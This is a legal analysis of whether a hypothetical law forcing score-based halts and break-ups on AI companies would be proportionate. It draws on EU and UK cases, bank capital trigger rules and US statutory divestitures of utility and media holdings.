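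Vivendi, a French media group, already controlled Telecom Italia. In 2016 it began a hostile campaign for Mediaset, a broadcaster that Silvio Berlusconi's family company controlled, and acquired 28.8 per cent of the shares. Mediaset complained to AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator. In 2017 AGCOM found that Vivendi was over the limit and ordered it to end the infringement. Vivendi moved 19.19 per cent of Mediaset to another company, which Telecompaper's *ECJ declares Italy freeze on Vivendi's Mediaset stake unlawful* (2020) identifies as a trust called Simon Fiduciaria. Vivendi also challenged the order in an Italian court.

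The Court of Justice accepted that protecting media pluralism can justify restricting a company's freedom to invest in another member state. It ruled against Italy because the thresholds did not serve that aim, for three reasons:

- Carrying content is different from producing it. A telecoms company may have no control over the programmes that pass through its network, and the law did not consider whether it had any.
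- The law defined electronic communications too narrowly. It left out retail mobile services, other services linked to the internet, and satellite broadcasting, although these had become the main way people reach the media.
- The law counted the revenue of an affiliated company as if the investor controlled it. Italian law presumed affiliation from a fifth of the votes, or a tenth in a listed company.

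The thresholds could not show whether a company was able to influence what the media said, so they bore "no relation to the risk to media pluralism". The Court's adviser had also doubted that a ceiling as low as 10 per cent was proportionate, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union summary of the opinion.

The Lazio administrative court applied the ruling on 16 December 2020 and annulled AGCOM's order, in a judgment that Apa and Bassini describe. Italy's 2021 media code still uses shares of revenue, but now as warning signs that lead AGCOM to investigate.

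An AI score could easily repeat all three mistakes. It might credit a cloud company with a fifth of the world's AI chips because the company owns them, even though it rents out nearly all of them and has no say in how its customers' models behave. A score that counts the compute used to train models but not the compute used to run them would miss a large part of the market. Miscounting minority stakes is probably the most tempting mistake, because large technology companies have bought so many of them in AI labs. Suppose a cloud company has 30 per cent of a market and owns a fifth of a lab that has another 25 per cent. The company's share is 55 per cent if the regulator counts the whole lab, and 35 per cent if it counts only a fifth of the lab. If the company has no real influence over the lab, its share should be 30 per cent.

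Under *Vivendi*, the measure does not have to be perfect. A score that roughly tracked a company's power, and counted affiliates only where the company could direct them, would have a reasonable chance of passing the suitability step. A forced sale based on training compute alone would have a poor chance, because training compute describes a model rather than what its owner can make other people do.

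### When nobody may argue that the danger is absent

A threshold that suits most companies can still produce the wrong result for one of them. *Michaniki AE v Ethniko Simvoulio Radiotileorasis* (2008), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities, deals with this problem. Greece had amended its constitution in 2001 to keep media owners out of public contracts, fearing that they would offer officials friendly coverage in exchange for a contract or threaten hostile coverage if they were refused. The ban extended to anyone with 5 per cent of a media company, and to relatives and business associates acting on an owner's behalf.

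The dispute began with a contract, budgeted at €51.7 million, for embankments on a new railway between Corinth and Kiato. The winning company later merged into another whose vice-chairman had a son on the boards of two media companies. Greece's broadcasting council cleared the vice-chairman because he was financially independent of his son. Michaniki, a losing bidder, argued that the constitution did not allow this exception.

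The Court of Justice accepted the aim of the Greek ban and said that Greece was best placed to judge the risk, but it held that the ban went further than necessary. The ban excluded every contractor with media ties on an irrebuttable presumption that they would distort the competition, so none could show that "in their case, there is no real risk". Lexgo's *Combating collusion between tenderers* explains that the Court reached the same conclusion about an Italian rule that automatically excluded linked companies bidding for the same contract. The companies had to be able to prove that they had not colluded.

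This is the opposite of the American position in *Murgia*. It is also the most serious European obstacle to the invented statute, because a score of 90 would create an irrebuttable presumption that only a sale can deal with the company's power. If a company must have a chance to answer when it stands to lose the right to bid for a railway contract, it surely must have one when it stands to lose half its business.

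The Court has applied similar reasoning to fines. In *Urbán* (2012), Hungarian inspectors checked a lorry driver's 15 tachograph sheets, which record driving and rest times, and found that one lacked the final mileage. Hungary imposed the same fine of 100,000 forints (about €330), nearly an average month's take-home pay, for every breach of the rules on these sheets, however trivial. The Court found the flat fine disproportionate because it took no account of how serious the breach was, but did not object to fining drivers who were not at fault.

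The ladder improves on the Hungarian fine by scaling its remedies with the score, but it still treats every company on a rung alike. A company at 70 and one at 79 face the same twelve-month halt, even if the first would have bought a small design studio and the second its main rival.

### Bank Mellat

The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) shows how judges apply proportionality when a government chooses whom to sanction. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in Britain's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The order took effect immediately, but Parliament had to approve it within 28 days, and the bank could ask the High Court to set it aside.

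The bank won on two grounds. The judges held by six votes to three that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond. The Treasury argued that the right to go to court afterwards was enough, but the majority thought this inadequate when an order takes effect immediately. They also saw no practical reason to act without warning, because the bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it. The Treasury could also have shown the bank in advance the material that a judge later made it disclose.

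The court split five to four on the second ground. Any bank that finances trade might unknowingly help somebody buy parts for a weapons programme, and the majority found that Bank Mellat posed no greater risk than comparable banks. They held that shutting out one bank while leaving the others alone was arbitrary, and disproportionate to anything it could achieve. They also counted it against the Treasury that ministers had given Parliament a different justification. The four dissenters, including Lord Reed, would have given the Treasury more latitude on a question of national security, and saw good reasons for not acting against every Iranian bank. The bank later claimed more than £1 billion in damages, and the two sides settled in 2019.

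A ladder partly avoids the second problem because its levels apply to every company, but a badly placed line could bring the problem back. If the line for a mandatory breakup is 90, and three companies in the same kind of business score 88, 89 and 91 with a measurement error of 3 points, the company that scored 91 could fairly argue that it poses the same risk as the other two. A government would then need a reason for choosing 90 other than having to draw the line somewhere.

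The case gives a company only limited help on notice, because the majority said that Parliament can exclude the duty to consult, expressly or by implication, and the invented statute does so expressly. British judges can declare such a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights but cannot strike it down.

### How existing laws approach a break-up

Two European laws let an authority break up a company, and each requires it to test proportionality as part of the procedure. The milder one is Article 18 of the Digital Markets Act, which Prighter's *Market investigation into systematic non-compliance* reproduces. The Commission must first investigate, normally within twelve months, whether a gatekeeper has systematically broken its duties under the Act and has kept or strengthened its position. It may impose remedies only if it finds both, and they must be "proportionate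 and necessary". These remedies can be structural and can include a temporary ban on acquisitions.

Article 18 also uses a numerical threshold. Non-compliance is systematic if the Commission has issued at least three decisions against the same gatekeeper within eight years, according to recital 75 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This resembles the count of convictions in *Dixon v. Love*, because the company can contest each decision in court. Unlike the Illinois driver, however, a gatekeeper with three decisions against it does not automatically lose anything. The count establishes systematic non-compliance, but the Commission must still show that the company has kept its position and that the remedy is proportionate.

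No company has come close. The European Commission's (2026) annual report, published in May, mentions two non-compliance decisions. Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report* says they fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, and that both fines are under appeal.

Germany's law goes further, because it allows a forced sale without any infringement. Section 32f of the competition act, which Germany published in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen und anderer Gesetze* (2023), lets the Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority, act after an inquiry into a whole industry. It must find a serious disturbance of competition that has persisted or recurred over three years and is unlikely to end within the next two. It may order a sale only under further conditions:

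- The company must be dominant in a market, or be one of the large digital companies that the authority has found to be of paramount importance across markets.
- The sale must be likely to remove the disturbance or greatly reduce it.
- Milder remedies, such as access to data or separate management, must be impossible, less effective or more burdensome for the company.
- The authority must consult the Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, and hold a public oral hearing unless everyone agrees to do without one.
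- Businesses that the company acquired through a cleared merger are protected for ten years.

The law also limits the loss from a bad price. An auditor values the business, and the company need not sell for less than half that value. If the business sells for less than its full value, the company receives half the difference. In the earlier example of a $40 billion business that sold for $30 billion, the company would get another $5 billion and could have refused any price below $20 billion.

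In March 2026, after the war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, Germany took two weeks to relax the conditions for remedies. The authority no longer has to show that a company contributed to a disturbance, or issue a separate decision finding one, which companies could challenge before any remedy followed. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) says the condition that other powers look insufficient was also removed, but the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), retains it, along with the last-resort rule for sales. Rengier and Preetz, who had advised an oil company on the bill, expect constitutional and EU law to make the authority apply the new wording proportionately anyway.

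Critics think even the 2023 version went too far. Nine business associations argued in DIHK's *Tightening of § 32 f GWB* (2026) that companies can neither foresee nor avoid orders that do not depend on wrongdoing, and that reorganising markets is a job for the legislature. That objection is a fairly good argument for a fixed ladder, because the legislature sets the thresholds and companies can foresee a published threshold more easily than a finding of "disturbance". Franck and Peitz (2024) defend section 32f, including its power to order sales, as a suitable supplement to antitrust law.

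The authority has not yet ordered a sale under section 32f. It opened its first case in March 2025, on wholesale fuel, and asked two price-reporting services, Argus Media and S&P Global, for information. A Düsseldorf court provisionally halted this in April 2026 because it doubted that the law allows compulsory requests for information in such cases, according to the authority's press release *Gericht stoppt Untersuchung des Kraftstoffgroßhandels*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the dispute on 23 February 2027, according to *BGH prüft Auskunftspflicht im Kraftstoffgroßhandel* (Schebitz, 2026). The case will then be almost two years old and still held up over whether the authority can compel the services to provide information, which makes it a strong example of the delay that supporters of automatic triggers want to avoid.

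### Whether automatic remedies must fail

The objection to automatic severe remedies applies wherever the threshold is set. Necessity and fair balance both depend on facts about the company, such as whether rivals could compete if they had access to its models, or how much of its research would survive a split. The invented statute makes the score the only relevant fact, so nobody may consider the others. A sale might still be the right remedy for a given company, but only by chance. The problem is worse because the remedies accumulate. A company that scores 92 must open its systems to rivals and sell part of itself, and no official asks whether opening its systems would have made the sale unnecessary.

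Defenders can reply that the legislature weighed proportionality when it wrote the ladder, and some good authority supports them. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a blanket ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, even though the ban blocked a small animal-rights group's advertisement. The court gave weight to Parliament's careful study of the alternatives, and reasoned that the stronger the general case for a rule, the less its effect in a single case matters.

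EU law also sometimes accepts a hard threshold. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Tenth Chamber), 10 July 2014* concerned an Italian rule that excluded companies from public contracts if their unpaid social-security contributions exceeded both €100 and 5 per cent of what they owed. The Libor consortium lost a contract with the city of Milan over €278 in unpaid contributions. The Court found the rule proportionate, partly because a precise threshold ensures that bidders are treated equally and know when they will be excluded. Sanchez-Graells notes that the Court later accepted exclusion even where the company had paid its debt before the contract was awarded.

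*Libor* and *Michaniki* are easier to reconcile than they look. In *Libor*, the unpaid contribution was itself the misconduct that Italy wanted to deter, so there was little left to disprove. In *Michaniki*, the media shareholding was only a sign of a danger that might not exist. An AI power score is much closer to the shareholding.

The strength of the reply depends on how often a sale is necessary when a company reaches the threshold. Suppose ten companies reach 90 over the years, and seven of them pose a danger that only a sale would deal with. The fixed rule would force three unnecessary sales, while a regulator that decides each case separately and gets one in five wrong would make two mistakes on average. If a sale were necessary in nine of the ten cases, the fixed rule would result in one mistake and the regulator would still average two. The fixed rule is therefore more accurate only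 if the share of cases in which a sale is necessary is larger than the share the regulator would judge correctly. Nobody can yet estimate how often a sale would be necessary, because no company has ever reached 90.

Legislatures also have a weaker justification than usual for skipping individual review, because a regulator could examine three AI companies without much trouble. In *James*, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British law that let tenants buy their landlords' houses without a separate inquiry into each sale, but there it accepted that examining many thousands of cases would be slow and expensive.

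A hardship exception would help only if it lets a company argue that the remedy is unnecessary in its case. The Greek law in *Michaniki* had an exception for relatives who acted independently. The Court gave it no weight, because a contractor with its own media ties still could not show that it posed no danger. An exception for sales that "would endanger essential services" has a similar gap. It protects the public from a disruptive sale, but a company cannot use it to argue that an access duty would have been enough.

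A better exception would let the company propose a milder remedy and prove, within perhaps 60 days, that it would reduce the danger about as much as a sale. The sale would be on hold until the decision. That would probably satisfy a European court if the score were also well designed, and it would be far quicker than section 32f. But the rung would then be a rebuttable presumption, much like the one for gatekeepers, and the score alone would no longer force a sale.

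## Bank capital rules that force action at set levels

The 1991 US banking rules called prompt corrective action are the closest working law to the invented statute. They impose increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital falls, ending with the loss of the whole company. Congress created them after a decade in which regulators had often let failing banks carry on while the losses grew. In testimony that year, GAO, Congress's audit agency, said that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases, and it recommended a "tripwire system".

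A bank's capital is the owners' stake, equal to its assets minus its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the public insurer that repays most depositors when a bank fails. A bank with $10 billion in assets and $9.5 billion in debts has $500 million of capital, or 5 per cent of its assets. If it loses $310 million on bad loans, it has $190 million left, or less than 2 per cent. Losing about 3 per cent of its assets can therefore move a bank from the top capital category to the bottom one.

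### Five categories and what follows from each

*Capital measures and capital categories*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), contains the levels for national banks and federal savings associations. The first three measures compare capital with risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The leverage ratio does not use these weights.

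| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

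A bank must meet every minimum to stay in the top two categories, so strength on one measure can't make up for weakness on another, as it could in a composite score. Regulators chose most of these levels, but Congress required the threshold for the bottom category to be at least 2 per cent, and no more than 65 per cent of the minimum leverage ratio. Regulators can therefore currently set it between 2 and 2.6 per cent.

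The consequences are in section 1831o of the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*.

| Category | Binds the bank directly | Regulator must | Regulator may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Pay no dividend or management fee that would leave it undercapitalized | – | Allow some share buybacks |
| Undercapitalized | File a recovery plan, usually within 45 days; not grow, acquire companies or enter new businesses without approval | Monitor the bank; decide on the plan, usually within 60 days | Use the measures in the next row if necessary |
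| Significantly undercapitalized | Pay senior executives no bonuses or increases without permission | Take at least one measure from a list | Choose the measure, including a new board or a divestiture |
| Critically undercapitalized | Stop paying subordinated debt after 60 days | Appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, or justify an alternative | Renew the alternative |

Nearly all the self-executing duties are prohibitions, and the heavier measures require a decision by an official. When a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the regulator must by default make it raise capital or merge, limit its dealings with affiliates and cap the interest it pays on deposits. But the regulator can drop any of these measures after determining that it would not serve the law's purpose. Divestiture never follows from the capital ratio alone. Before ordering a bank to sell a subsidiary, for example,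 the regulator must find that the subsidiary is close to insolvency and poses a significant risk to the bank, or is likely to drain the bank's assets or earnings.

The right to a hearing also depends on how much judgment the regulator exercises. A bank gets no hearing before its ratio puts it in a lower category. A regulator that wants to treat a bank more harshly because of unsafe practices must first offer notice and a hearing, and it cannot put a bank in the bottom category on those grounds. For orders of intermediate severity, the regulations normally give a national bank at least 14 days to respond, though the regulator may act at once and consider an appeal later. An executive the bank must dismiss gets a hearing within 30 days of asking, but has to prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to rebuild its capital.

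When a bank falls to the lowest capital level, "critically undercapitalized", its regulator has 90 days to appoint a conservator to run it or a receiver to wind it up. The regulator can take another action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that action would work better, and that decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the calendar quarter that starts 270 days after it reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver. A bank is exempt only if it has positive net worth, sustainable earnings, fewer bad loans and a recovery plan that it is following, and the heads of its regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

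A regulator can give the bank about a year to recover if it uses all the permitted time, but it can also close the bank sooner. Once a receiver takes over, a national bank has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the receiver. The invented statute allows no time to recover and no such lawsuit.

### Why a hearing can come after a seizure

In May 1946 federal officials took over the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without warning. They later alleged, among other things, that a director had removed a $50,000 cheque during an inspection and that someone had falsified the records. In *Mallonee v. Fahey* (1946), a U.S. District Court held that due process required notice and a hearing, and it returned the association to its managers.

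In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Jackson conceded that seizing a bank first and giving it a hearing later was "a drastic procedure", but he reasoned that a bank could not keep its credit during an investigation and that supervisors had almost always acted this way. He also held that the association could not keep a charter obtained under the statute while attacking one of the charter's vital conditions.

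*Fahey* doesn't settle what happens if there is no later hearing. Officials had offered one, and the association had obtained an injunction to stop it. The Court also left open whether judges could review the outcome, and whether a bank had a remedy if supervisors maliciously destroyed its credit.

Jackson's worry about credit was realistic. The Federal Circuit described an example in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994). In June 1985, the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, began a surprise investigation of a New York bank after an informant's tip. He concluded that the bank was treating some of its deposits as outside investments, and started to prepare an order to stop it. Rumours of the investigation then set off a run by depositors, and he declared the bank insolvent before he could issue the order.

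The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) concerned action against a person rather than a bank. A grand jury had indicted Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for making false statements to the FDIC, which then suspended him without a hearing. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60. The Court unanimously upheld this procedure, reasoning that the government may act before a hearing in limited cases if it has an important interest in prompt action and a "substantial assurance" that the action is not baseless. The indictment provided that assurance because the grand jury, an independent body, had found probable cause.

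An earlier version of the same law offered no hearing, either before or after suspension. A lower court found this unconstitutional in *Feinberg v. FDIC* (1976), and Congress responded by adding a hearing after suspension. But the judges also thought it arguable that no hearing would be necessary if every indictment led automatically to suspension. This may be the most direct judicial support for the government lawyer's argument about a score of 91. However, the Supreme Court only reported the remark in a footnote in *Mallen*, and an AI company's score would not normally have the backing of an independent body like a grand jury.

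### What the owners of a bank can expect

In *California Housing Securities Inc v. United States* (1992), the Federal Circuit ruled against the owners of Saratoga Savings and Loan, which officials had taken over in November 1989 and mostly liquidated the following June. The owners had argued that seizing a bank's buildings, accounts and management looked much more like a physical taking than putting a cable on a landlord's roof did.

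The court reasoned that Saratoga had never had a full right to keep the government out. Saratoga had accepted federal deposit insurance, and with it a rule that officials could take control if unsafe practices or breaches of the law substantially reduced its assets. California required savings associations to have this insurance, but the owners had chosen to enter the business. They could challenge the seizure in court, but could not expect compensation if it was lawful.

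The same court applied this reasoning to Golden Pacific. Investors in a bank could not reasonably expect the government to stop enforcing banking law, so the claim failed whether the closure was a physical occupation or regulation. The court did not decide which it was.

The Saratoga decision distinguished *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), in which the government had to compensate a mining company after the President ordered a takeover of mines to deal with a strike. The rules that allowed the takeover had appeared suddenly, after Pewee had decided to mine coal. An AI company that built its data centres before Congress passed a ladder would be in a similar position to Pewee.

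If investors bought in after the law passed, their knowledge of the risk would help the government's case, but it can't be a complete defense. Otherwise a government could avoid compensation for any seizure by announcing it in advance. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to bar a takings claim just because the owner had acquired the land after the restriction took effect.

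### How well the triggers worked

The rules had their first serious test in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period:

- 270 had failed;
- 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks;
- 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund;
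- 30 were open and in neither kind of trouble.

All 270 banks that failed after reaching a trigger cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first reaching a trigger, and their median loss was 29.1 per cent. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

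*Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies that found a higher average loss rate at failed banks after the rules took effect than before. This is weak evidence against the rules, because the banks of 2008 faced an unusually severe crash. FDIC officials also said that banks commonly held extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and GAO's figures can't show how many avoided trouble by doing so.

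The clearest problem was that capital fell too late. When a borrower stops paying, the loan goes bad before the loss reduces the bank's capital. In the third quarter of 2007, bad loans were already 2.22 per cent of assets at the banks that would later fail, against 0.78 per cent at comparable healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the banks that reached a trigger and then failed had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters. In a review published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the banking regulators' inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately but that relying on capital had inherent limits.

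Regulators already had the power to step in early but often didn't use it. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 per cent had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days. GAO therefore did not conclude that regulators should have more freedom, and recommended that they consider additional triggers based on other signs of trouble.

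Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank also counted as well capitalized shortly before they failed in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity of $16 billion. Its depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), examiners had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 but had not moved to enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank's assets had also grown by 198 per cent from 2019 to 2021, against a median of 33 per cent at 19 similar banks. GAO asked Congress to require triggers that do not depend on capital, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

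This record gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI. Regulators who could choose whether to act often waited too long, as supporters of automatic triggers would expect. But a trigger based on the wrong number also took effect too late, even though bankers and economists had been measuring capital for generations.

A composite score can do better. GAO combined measures of earnings, bad loans, liquidity and other factors into a model and applied it to data from early 2008. Banks that later failed without reaching a trigger had, on average, about a 20 per cent estimated chance of failing within a year, against 3 per cent for healthy banks. But GAO could check its model against hundreds of failures, and nobody has a comparable list of AI companies that became dangerously powerful, so the weights in a power score would be much closer to guesswork.

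### Banco Popular

European law lets officials dispose of a bank overnight, but a capital ratio alone cannot trigger this. For a large bank, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, must first find that the bank is failing or likely to fail, that no private solution would work in time, and that intervention is in the public interest.

In the spring of 2017, depositors were withdrawing their money from Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank. On 6 June its directors told the European Central Bank that it was likely to fail. Early the next morning the Single Resolution Board wiped out the investments of the shareholders and some creditors and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. Nobody had asked the shareholders for their views. A provisional valuation had put the bank's worth between €1.3 billion and minus €8.2 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. The bank had run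 short of cash while its reported capital still met the legal minimum, so a capital trigger would not have forced action.

The General Court of the European Union rejected the shareholders' main challenges on 1 June 2022. In *Fundación Tatiana Pérez de Guzmán el Bueno v SRB*, it accepted that they could rely on the right to be heard, but held that the EU could limit that right in this case because telling them in advance would have alerted the market and accelerated the withdrawals. It also found no disproportionate interference with their property, because the bank was failing and they could have expected nothing from an ordinary insolvency. The Court of Justice dismissed appeals by other former shareholders in 2024.

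The shareholders could comment later, on compensation. Under EU law, they must not end up worse off than in an ordinary insolvency, and the Board invited written comments before deciding in 2020 that they were owed nothing. Unlike the owners of the Bulgarian banks, they could also have a court review the decision, though this took five years.

### Which of these conditions an AI company shares

The bank cases depend heavily on a bargain in which a bank receives a charter and insured deposits from the state and in return accepts supervision and the possibility of seizure. US law does not require a licence to train an AI model, and no public fund insures an AI company's customers against its failure. Congress could create a licence, but an existing company that needed one to stay in business would have little choice about accepting its terms. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the Supreme Court held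 that permission to sell produce was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. The government would have a better argument against a company that had accepted public guarantees for its data centres on clearly stated terms.

Banks also report their capital every quarter under detailed accounting rules, and examiners visit to check the books. Unlike a composite power score, an audited count of training compute could come fairly close to that standard.

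The clearest reason for seizing a bank before giving it a hearing is the danger of a run, which also explains Dodd-Frank's 24-hour court review. An AI company faces little of that danger. If news of a hearing frightened away its customers, the company would lose power, which is what the regulator wants. Even a sudden jump in capability would justify a short halt rather than a sale.

A failing bank's owners also usually have little left to lose. At the critical level, a bank with $10 billion in assets has at most $200 million of tangible equity on its books. If it fails with the median loss that GAO found, the insurance fund loses about $2.8 billion, or 14 times as much. Closing such a bank by mistake is unfair to its owners, but waiting can cost the public far more. An AI company that scores 91, by contrast, may be one of the most valuable in the world. If a mistaken break-up destroyed a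 tenth of the value of a $400 billion company, its shareholders would lose $40 billion, and the break-up would not have saved an insurance fund from a loss.

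## Divestiture ordered by statute

Legislatures have also made profitable companies sell valuable businesses without anyone proving that the companies broke the law. The largest American example is the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. By then a few groups controlled much of the country's electricity and gas through pyramids of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. The North American Company headed a pyramid of about 80 corporations worth more than $2.3 billion, which supplied electricity to over three million customers and also ran railways and amusement parks. Congress wanted to break up such groups partly because it thought them "too big to permit the functioning of democratic institutions", which is close to the worry behind an AI ladder.

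### The utility empires

The Act limited each holding company to one connected electricity or gas system, plus related businesses and sometimes a few smaller systems nearby. Divestiture was not automatic, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to give each company notice and a hearing and determine which of its properties formed a single system before ordering it to dispose of the rest.

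The Act used a numerical trigger only to decide who counted as a holding company. Anyone with 10 per cent of a utility's votes was presumed to control it but could try to prove otherwise. North American held less than a fifth of the votes in Detroit Edison and in Pacific Gas & Electric, and both utilities denied that it controlled them. The SEC rejected both claims after hearings, and the courts let its findings stand, though the judges split evenly over Pacific Gas.

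North American also offered to prove that it had committed none of the abuses that led Congress to act. In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court considered this irrelevant. Congress could legislate for the whole industry without proof of harm in each case, because the break-up rule was "not designed to punish past offenders" but to remove possible sources of harm. The case is strong authority for forcing a sale without wrongdoing, but North American had already had a hearing on what it could keep. The Act also gave companies at least a year to comply with an order, and the SEC could extend that by another year.

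Later that year the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a harsher remedy in *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC*. The SEC had ordered two companies in the middle of the Electric Bond and Share pyramid to dissolve. Until 1935 neither had an office or an employee of its own. Through one of them, Bond and Share controlled subsidiaries worth $654 million with an investment of $17.5 million. The Court left the choice of remedy largely to the SEC. It also read the Act to require notice and a hearing for shareholders wherever the Constitution did, although the section on dissolution did not expressly grant shareholders either one.

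The companies had proposed milder plans, but only after more than a year of hearings. The SEC examined the plans, found them inadequate on their face and refused to hold a separate hearing. The Court approved this procedure. So a law could probably set a firm deadline on an AI company's right to propose an alternative to a sale.

The Senate's bill was much closer to an automatic trigger. It required every holding company to stop being one within five years unless it obtained a certificate from the Federal Power Commission. The House insisted on dropping that clause, and the hearings that replaced it were slow. The ruling on North American came more than ten years after Congress passed the Act.

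### Sixteen local monopolies

The FCC came closer to forcing sales by rule alone. In 1975 it barred anyone from acquiring both a daily newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same community. It let most existing combinations continue, but ordered a break-up where one owner had a town's only daily paper and either its only broadcasting station or its only television station.

Applying the test meant counting to one, not measuring a percentage, and the result left little to dispute. Eighteen combinations met it. The FCC exempted two on its own initiative and gave the other sixteen until 1 January 1980, almost five years, to sell either the paper or the station. It had found no pattern of abuse by such owners. It admitted that any line would be somewhat arbitrary but said it had to draw one.

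In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the whole scheme without dissent. A lower court had wanted the FCC to break up nearly all existing combinations. The justices thought it rational to limit forced sales to local monopolies, because requiring more sales would disrupt good stations and might transfer them to out-of-town owners.

Instead of holding a hearing before ordering a sale, the FCC let an owner ask for a waiver if it could not find a buyer, if the only offers were artificially low, if the town could not support the paper and station under separate owners, or if keeping the two together would better serve the rule's purpose. The last ground let a company argue that the sale was a mistake in its case, an argument the invented statute forbids. The FCC had also received comments on its proposal from nearly 200 parties and heard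 three days of oral argument.

The decision is weaker authority for AI divestiture than it looks, because the FCC's power to order sales came from its power to refuse licence renewal. Every station needed a federal licence that came up for renewal every three years, and AI companies hold no such licence.

### Thirty per cent, twice

The FCC had much less success with cable television. In 1992 Congress told the agency to limit how many subscribers one cable company could serve, so that no company could unfairly block new channels from reaching viewers. Congress left the number to the FCC, which chose 30 per cent of the market and had to defend that limit in court twice.

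The FCC started with the number of subscribers that a new channel needs to survive. It divided this by the total number of subscribers, and then by the proportion of a company's customers who typically receive a channel it carries. The result was the share of the market that had to stay open to a new channel if the largest companies refused to carry it.

| | Version reviewed in 2001 | Version reviewed in 2009 |
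|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needs | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| Total subscribers | 80 million | 96 million |
| Proportion of customers reached | 50% | 27.42% |
| Market that must stay open | 40% | 70% |
| Large companies assumed to refuse | Two | One |
| Resulting cap | 30% | 30% |

If only one cable company refused to carry a channel, a cap of 60 per cent on each company's share of subscribers would be low enough. The FCC halved the cap to 30 per cent in case the two largest companies both refused. In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the D.C. Circuit found no evidence that cable companies had colluded or were likely to. It also held that the statute did not cover two companies that independently rejected the same channel, and it sent the cap back to the FCC to reconsider.

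The FCC then dropped the second refusal, changed the other figures and arrived at 30 per cent again. The result depended mostly on the new figure for customers reached. With the old figure of 50 per cent, the new calculation would have required only about 40 per cent of the market to stay open, and the cap would have been 60 per cent. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the D.C. Circuit struck the cap down as arbitrary, mainly because the FCC had again failed to account properly for satellite television, although the court had told it to in 2001 and satellite companies now served a third of subscribers.

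An agency that sets the divestiture level for AI companies at a composite score of 90 would have to justify that number in the same way, and I doubt anyone could do it yet. The FCC at least knew what a cable company might do with its power and could estimate when a channel would fail. An AI regulator would need evidence that a company scoring 90 can do something dangerous that a company scoring 80 cannot. A company could demand that evidence before it was ordered to divest. Comcast could sue before the FCC enforced the cap because the cap had discouraged it from pursuing a deal.

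In *Time Warner*, the court reviewed the cap more strictly than it would an ordinary economic rule because cable companies choose what to show, so the cap limited their speech. AI companies would probably make the same argument about their models' output. *Comcast* did not depend on the speech argument, since a court can strike down any agency rule that ignores important evidence.

### A number that Congress wrote

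Congress avoids this kind of review when it sets the limit by statute. In 2004 it barred any owner of television stations from reaching more than 39 per cent of the national audience. An owner that exceeded the limit by acquiring another station had two years to comply. The FCC's *National Broadcast Television Ownership Rules* (2007) adopted the limit without inviting public comment, on the ground that Congress had left the agency no discretion.

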